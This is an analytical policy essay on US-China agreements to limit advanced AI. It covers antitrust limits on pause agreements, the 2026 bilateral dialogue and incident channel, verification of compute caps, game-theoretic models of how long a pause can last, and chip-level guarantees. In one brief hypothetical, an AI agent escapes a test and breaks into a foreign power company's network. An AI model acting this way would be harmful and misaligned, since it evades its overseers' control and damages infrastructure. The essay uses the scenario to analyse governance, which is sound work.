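Executives have sometimes proposed more than transparency. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, backed by an international organization.

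Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to delay better products. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a promise between competitors could easily qualify. A safety motive may not protect them. An engineers' society once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

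A company can still slow down alone, and sharing safety research carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. Companies could also follow a kind of tit for tat, each holding back as long as it sees the others doing so, because American courts do not treat similar behavior alone as proof of an illegal agreement. But they would lack an agreed definition of cheating and a shared way to check for it, the two things institutionalists think rivals need most. Legislators could solve this by setting the pace themselves or by exempting safety agreements from competition law.

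### How foreign rivals weaken domestic rules

Domestic law can solve the problem between companies but leave the same problem between countries, because a government that can make its own companies hold back may not want to. In the assurance table, holding back makes sense for country A only if B is at least one-third likely to hold back too. If A's leaders think the chance is 20 percent, they will let their companies race, even if every company would accept a common limit.

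American politics shows some of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on using copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning that race. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists competitiveness among the issues that stalled the federal debate over AI safety rules, leaving California to act first. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that even the state laws may face federal opposition. California's law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so it would do little to restrain a government-run race.

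It is less clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that China does not talk or act in public as though it were trying to build superintelligence first, and that American technology companies have done much of the lobbying based on the threat of China building it first. They add that the United States has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, which is odd behavior for a country in a race for survival. This is useful evidence against the claim that both countries are already racing as hard as they can, but weaker evidence about what China will do next, since a government racing in secret would also say little in public.

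Foreign competition is also a better argument against some rules than others. A limit on how fast companies can train new models would shrink the United States' lead if China ignored the limit. Incident reports take very little time, and stricter security against theft would help preserve the lead. A government worried about China therefore has reason to require better security even if it rejects every proposal to slow down.

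## Could limits on AI development be verified?

The United States and China have no treaty limiting how they develop AI, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet. But in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks about advanced AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

### What the two governments have agreed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng worked out the plan in a twelve-hour session in New York on September 20. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for critical threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

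Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the White House four days later. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits (the Trump administration now uses that term for AI in general). The next exchange was due by November, and the two countries also agreed to establish the incident channel. The Chinese statement is softer. It says the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, in the passage quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). It adds that AI must stay under human control, which echoes the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

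On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

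Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to the official Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

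The two governments therefore added some broad promises in Shenzhen, and the one about military AI would be very hard to check. A drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target, and its owner could switch between the two with a software update. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would also count as "involved". Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless clear limits define which decisions stay with humans. The promise may still hold, because neither government wants to lose control of its own weapons.

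### What a warning channel can do

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, like the missile-launch notifications that outlasted New START, rather than arms control. The dialogue and the channel don't restrain either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement.

An institutionalist would expect a modest benefit from measures such as warning a rival about AI accidents. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would have to guess whether Washington had ordered the attack, and a later denial would do little to convince them. A warning sent before the Chinese had noticed anything would be more believable, because a government that had planned the attack would have little reason to reveal it.

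The American government may not be able to send the warning quickly enough. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, so a company could know about a runaway agent for two weeks before any official did. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that embarrassed it or revealed how capable its models were.

The channel could also be useful because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and their officials would get some practice in dealing with each other. But it would not change the incentives to race. If exchanging testing methods revealed that the two countries' best models were about equally capable, it could even make the race more dangerous, as happens in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model when close rivals learn their relative positions.

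### Checking a cap on computing power

Inspectors could verify a limit on AI development only if they could measure what it restricts. The most common suggestion is to limit the computing power used in training. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and the total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A treaty could ban any training run that exceeds an agreed number of operations.

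Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses to decide which developers its law covers. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. These are rough figures for a 2022 chip.

| Chips used | Days to reach the cap | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,894 (about 8 years) | 1.4 megawatts |
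| 10,000 | 289 | 14 megawatts |
| 30,000 | 96 | 42 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 | 140 megawatts |

A cheat with 1,000 chips would probably give up before finishing. One with 100,000 would finish within a month, but would need as much electricity as more than 100,000 homes, which is hard to hide. The difficult cases are in between. Newer chips are faster, so a cheat would need fewer of them, but a higher cap would require more.

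Daley describes how the monitoring might work under an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of big computing clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and request access to a site if something didn't match. The agreement provides warning without capping anything, but verifying a cap would require much the same evidence.

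| What inspectors check | How a state could cheat | What else inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of chips | Leave some chips off the list | How much computing the state could mobilize in a crisis |
| Data centers and their power use | Split one run among several sites, companies or countries | Which sites do military or intelligence work |
| How the chips are connected and used | Disguise training as ordinary service to customers | Where the bottlenecks are, and when a company runs its experiments |
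| Training records | Omit or falsify part of a run | How a leading company builds its models |

Small errors in counting chips matter. If a country declares a million chips and the inspectors' own estimate is accurate to within 3 percent, 30,000 chips could be missing without inspectors being able to prove it. According to the first table, the country could use those chips to break the cap in 96 days. If the estimate were accurate to within 1 percent, the country could hide only 10,000 chips and would need 289 days. The same percentage error hides more chips as countries buy more of them, so the count would have to become more accurate over time.

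In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training records. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of the steps between snapshots. Inspectors could then repeat some of the steps and see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. If a company had falsified a tenth of its record and inspectors repeated 20 pieces chosen at random, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. This works only on chips the inspectors know about, so Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory.

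The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Daley points out that monitors provide no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the company has trained and copied the model. Nobody could then be sure of deleting every copy, whereas a missile that breaks a treaty can be destroyed. With 100,000 chips, there would be less than a month in total to respond, so monitors would need evidence during the run.

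A cap on the computing power used in training can also fail even if everyone obeys it. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the cap and still train a model that would once have taken eight times as much computing power. Developers can also improve a model's performance without more training by giving it more time to reason when people use it. Daley therefore treats computing power as a useful warning sign for now and expects that negotiators will have to change what they monitor.

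### Civilian and military computing

The same chips can train a chatbot or a program that picks targets, and businesses throughout the economy use them. A ban on military AI would therefore fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where inspectors have to look closely but governments can't risk letting them.

A cap on the size of training runs avoids part of this difficulty, because inspectors need to know a run's size but not its purpose. The SALT I negotiators made a similar choice when they limited launchers instead of missiles. But checking the cap would still expose secrets, since one data center may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and the army at the same time. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to find and identify, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

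Daley's main warning is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying shares less. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, and the rival's domestic skeptics use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI may not help because, as Vaynman warned, it also makes harmless-looking data more revealing. A government also has to consider what future software might find in the data it hands over today.

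How much uncertainty is acceptable is a political judgment. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a country might muffle a secret explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, and supporters and opponents assumed different answers. Someone can always imagine another way to cheat, and a cap on computing would invite the same argument about hidden data centers.

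The warning is persuasive, but the INF Treaty suggests that the cycle can stop. The United States dropped its demand for unlimited inspections because they would have applied to American factories too. A government has a reason to demand less intrusive inspections if it must accept the same ones itself. This restraint is weaker if one side's secrets are worth much more than the other's, and the leader in AI may think its secrets are.

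### What exists and what is still a design

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Researchers have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system will do something harmful, and methods for examining a model's inner workings don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. This objection is strong against a treaty that bans dangerous behavior but weaker against a cap on computing, because chips and electricity are physical, which is much of the reason people propose such caps.

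Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He reviewed verification in three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, for AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, the foreseeable problems could become about as manageable as those that nuclear negotiators had overcome. To prepare, engineers would need to develop affordable and secure ways to check hardware without exposing what it was being used for. Governments would need to build an incomplete monitoring system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly if they later decided they wanted a treaty.

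Some of the tools already exist. Satellites can find large data centers, and some commercial AI chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and running approved software. Neither method reveals how large a training run was, which would require chips or attached devices that report a run's size and nothing else. Researchers have reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks, according to Daley, but whether such a system could withstand a hostile government is still conjecture.

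A 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely separate ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. If they were fully independent and each had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. But Baker and colleagues acknowledged that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined attackers. The methods that rely on people need the least engineering, but an employee who reports a secret military project takes a far greater risk in some countries than in others.

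Even a perfect device could not monitor chips it was not attached to. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might prove that a declared run stayed under the cap, but it can't rule out a second run on unmonitored chips.

Optimists reply that these chips are unusually easy to track at the source. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nuclear inspectors never had such an advantage, because uranium is found in many countries. If a treaty required a few factories to report every chip they made, a state would struggle to collect 30,000 in secret.

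The argument is strong for chips from those factories, but American policy may be weakening it. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Washington restricts what China can buy and that a further rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign governments can learn less from TSMC's records and depend more on China's permission to inspect its factories. Daley adds that any system would need help from the other countries that host data centers, since a company can rent computing power abroad.

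The two governments could test monitoring methods together before they agree on any limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for nuclear explosions, and its methods later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants much shorter rounds for AI, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises in which companies, chip makers and independent scientists try to cheat the proposed systems and measure how much information those systems leak. The new dialogue could include some of this work, though Bessent has so far spoken of exchanging ways to test models, which is different from counting chips.

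## How long could an AI agreement hold?

Even if the United States and China both stopped training more capable AI, and inspectors confirmed it, the agreement could become less safe every month. Companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers, and a government that secretly restarted training could use those chips. A treaty that bans missiles leaves little reason to expand a missile factory, but companies would still have reason to expand data centers, because most of the work done there would be legal.

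### A window that shrinks during the pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how quickly the response window would shrink. This window is the time a state has to detect and answer a breakout. In the main example, a follower is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the gap.

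Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research speed would double with each year of the pause. If the follower secretly restarted after one year, it would catch up in 8.61 months, or in 5.74 months if it restarted after two years.

In the bargaining theorists' examples, a state could see its rival growing stronger and might attack before it was too late. Under an AI agreement, only the rival's ability to cheat would grow. Its models would stay the same, and the gap between the two countries' models would look the same throughout.

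### What monitoring has to achieve, and what it can cost

Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep the pause. Gan assumes that each values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that they share control equally unless one breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

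| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, an AI agreement is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a rival's breakout in time can restart its own program, and it would want to, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

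Let f be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−fw). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2e^(−fw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−fw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires fw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, f has to be at least 0.0319.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27f. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an f above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that level, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

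| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (f) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months after month 18.9. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would make the agreement worth less to both countries than racing, which is worth 1.0. This limits how long rivals can pause, whereas the war constraint in Fearon's model limited how deeply they could cut their arms.

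The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long a country needs to restart its program after finding a violation.

| Cost of monitoring | Last month if restarting is immediate | Last month if restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never possible | Never possible |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the window must be at least 13.79 months, but it is only 12 months on the first day. The 31.8-month date comes instead from the pause's scheduled end. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted.

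### Why a 32 percent chance of detection might not reassure anyone

To deter cheating, a country needs only a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time, because the cheat has a lot to lose. The cheat's payoff is 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it isn't. At those odds the average is 2.5, the same as the payoff from keeping the pause. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, monitoring also didn't have to be very good to deter cheating.

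But if a country cheats anyway, it will probably succeed. Its leaders might cheat because they value winning more than their rival thinks. If an unanswered breakout were worth 3.5 to them instead of 3.2, cheating would be worth 2.7 on average and they would try it.

A government might therefore want better odds than deterrence requires. To cut the chance of a successful breakout at the start of the pause to 10 percent, f would have to be about 0.19. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time.

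### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan invented the payoffs, and he describes the dates as consequences of his inputs rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. Small changes to the inputs move the dates a lot. If the leader expected to get 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the last date would fall to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fall to month 2.9.

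A more dangerous race doesn't always make an agreement easier to sustain. The game's catastrophe risks are milder than those in the AI development scenario behind Gan's model, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed three-year pause has a 2.3 percent chance. At those odds, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable at once, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

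The follower in the main example is also weak, with its own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. That seems low for a country with China's technology industry. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would make an agreement possible at the start, because the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months.

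On the other hand, overtaking a leader that has paused might not be decisive. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead during the pause, but the leader restarts after three years and is still the first to reach AI that is better than human scientists, in month 39.6. The date of overtaking matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

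Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the harm from exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Under his formula, the agreement fails from the start if the cost of monitoring rises by about 74 percent. So there would be no deal if exposing secrets did three-quarters as much harm as monitoring costs, and that harm grew in proportion to the monitoring.

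Affordable monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to restart, both will, just as mutual arming remained stable in the repeated game. Gan assumes that every finding is true, whereas a real government could mistake a burst of ordinary computing for a breakout. The analysis also omits some factors that would favor cooperation, such as repeated renewals, which would lengthen the shadow of the future.

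The countries could make the agreement last longer. Gan considers a pause in which both also carry out the same safety research and verify it. The follower could still catch up just as quickly, but if this research cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, the pause would be worth more to both countries. The shortest workable window would then fall from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The countries could also stop adding chips, since growth in computing power is what shortens the window in his model. But this would hurt every business that wanted more computing power, including those not involved in developing better models.

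### The five years of Plan A

The pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would last much longer than 18.9 months. The group, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, calls this one Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

As Gan summarizes the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. They declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centers, train models only in audited clusters, and make their research transparent.

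Gan's equations imply that if the follower waited four years into such a pause before cheating, it would catch up in about two months. Deterring it would then take about six times as much monitoring as on the first day. Both countries would pay for that only if monitoring cost roughly 70 percent less than in his main example. These estimates are rough, because his example pauses AI at an earlier stage, when it can automate machine learning engineering but is not yet as good as top human experts. More capable AI could speed up a secret project further.

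Plan A's openness could make monitoring more effective, since a company would struggle to hide an important discovery. But if research is public, neither country may have much of the lead that gives the leading country in Gan's analysis time to respond. When two countries have equal capability and computing power, the window for an agreement depends on how far ahead a cheat must get to do serious harm. Gan finds that the agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a cheat needs the equivalent of a 12-month lead, but can't begin if six months is enough.

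None of this proves that a five-year pause would fail. The governments in Plan A would have six years between the initial agreement and the pause to make monitoring cheaper. But they should not assume that inspections adequate for the first year of the pause would still suffice in the fifth.

### Which agreement gives a cheat the smallest lead?

Governments could also build the limits into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adding a secure processor to each AI chip. In one kind of agreement, the processor would report what the chip had done but would not prevent violations. In another, it would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size, and changing the rules would require signatures from all or most participating states.

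Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would usually be more stable if chips only reported on compliance than if they enforced the rules. If chips only report, a country can break out at any time, but its rival can restart as soon as it notices. If chips enforce the rules, a country that secretly finds a flaw could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. The rival would then need time to unlock them, and the cheating country could build up a larger lead.

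Their model shows why the size of that lead matters. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and the first country to defect wins with probability p, defecting is worth

1.5 × 0.9 × p

This is more than 1 only if p is above 0.74. A country that gained just a few days would have little more than an even chance of winning, so it would keep the agreement. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would fall to 0.56, and even a small head start could make breaking the agreement tempting.

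If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even a country certain to win does better by cooperating. Aarne and Petrie put that threshold at 67 percent when winning is worth 1.5, but their own formula gives 33 percent, so their case for cooperation is stronger on this point than they claim. It is weaker in another respect, because they treat losing to a rival as no better than catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the chance of winning at which a country would defect would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

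Reporting also has a serious weakness. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Aarne and Petrie accept that enforced rules would be better if a country that cheated could win, or do catastrophic damage, before anyone responded. If reporting were almost immediate, the cheating country would have to do so within hours, which they thought implausible in 2025.

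Under Gan's model, the best choice could change during a long pause. Reporting works well when a country has months to respond, but less well as that time shrinks, and the number of chips available for a sudden race keeps growing. Both governments would need to trust the design of either system. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing commercial security chips would often not be secure enough, and that a government might suspect a hidden flaw in any chip its rival designed.

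### When should the limits end?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how countries could agree to lift limits on AI. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave. An AI agreement needs more than rules for leaving if its members want to resume development once it is safe.

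A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before the danger has passed, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. Members could instead keep the limits until current AI stops causing serious incidents. But someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose, and safe behavior by today's models is poor evidence about stronger ones. Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be the most accurate guide to when the limits should end, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

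He therefore recommends limiting training for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for raising the limit. If members can't agree on those conditions by then, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it. This gives researchers time to learn what safe development requires, but it postpones the hardest question. A country that wants to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end.

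An end date also affects the incentive to cheat. In the repeated game, a known last round could undermine cooperation from the start. In Gan's example, a known end date helps toward the end of the agreement, because a secret project needs time to catch up. His baseline agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the follower would need another 6.89 months to overtake the leader. A pause of about 26 months would therefore end before the follower could complete a breakout that monitoring could not affordably deter, while a five-year pause would leave ample time for one.

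Finke would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members would not want to stay bound by the limits while it caught up.

The remaining members might prefer more warning before a country withdraws. After about three years of Gan's pause, the follower could overtake a still-paused leader in less than four months. A notice period would then protect the leader only if inspectors stayed until it ended, or if the leader could restart as soon as its rival broke the limits. It would not protect the leader against a country that cheated without announcing its withdrawal.

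### Are real windows already getting shorter?

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

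This is a problem for an agreement based on counting chips, because AI may allow a secret project to do more with the same number of chips. In Gan's model, the follower's own research doubles in speed during each year of the pause, so a follower that was twice as fast from the start would begin at the speed Gan's follower reaches after 12 months. The table shows the possible effect of applying METR's range to the follower and leaving everything else unchanged.

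| Speed of the follower's own research | Window at the start of the pause | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's example | 12 months | 18.9 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 10.7 months | 14.4 |
| Twice as fast | 8.61 months | 6.9 |
| Three times as fast | Just under 6.89 months | Never possible |

These figures probably overstate the change so far. METR studied one leading American company, and a follower may not have AI that helps its researchers as much. If only the leader speeds up, its six-month lead represents more progress, and the follower may need longer to catch up, but the leader's breakout would become more dangerous. The table may also count some of the same effect twice, because Gan already assumes that better AI speeds up research.

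METR's estimate is uncertain too. Infobae notes that the index behind it covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

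The assessment also suggests how hard it would be to notice a breakout quickly. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR reached a higher figure partly because it had data on Anthropic's unreleased models. A rival government watching only public models would miss such evidence. Even with the company's help, METR needed 11 weeks, more than a third of the 6.89 months that Gan's countries need to detect a breakout and respond. A government hiding a breakout would not help inspectors.
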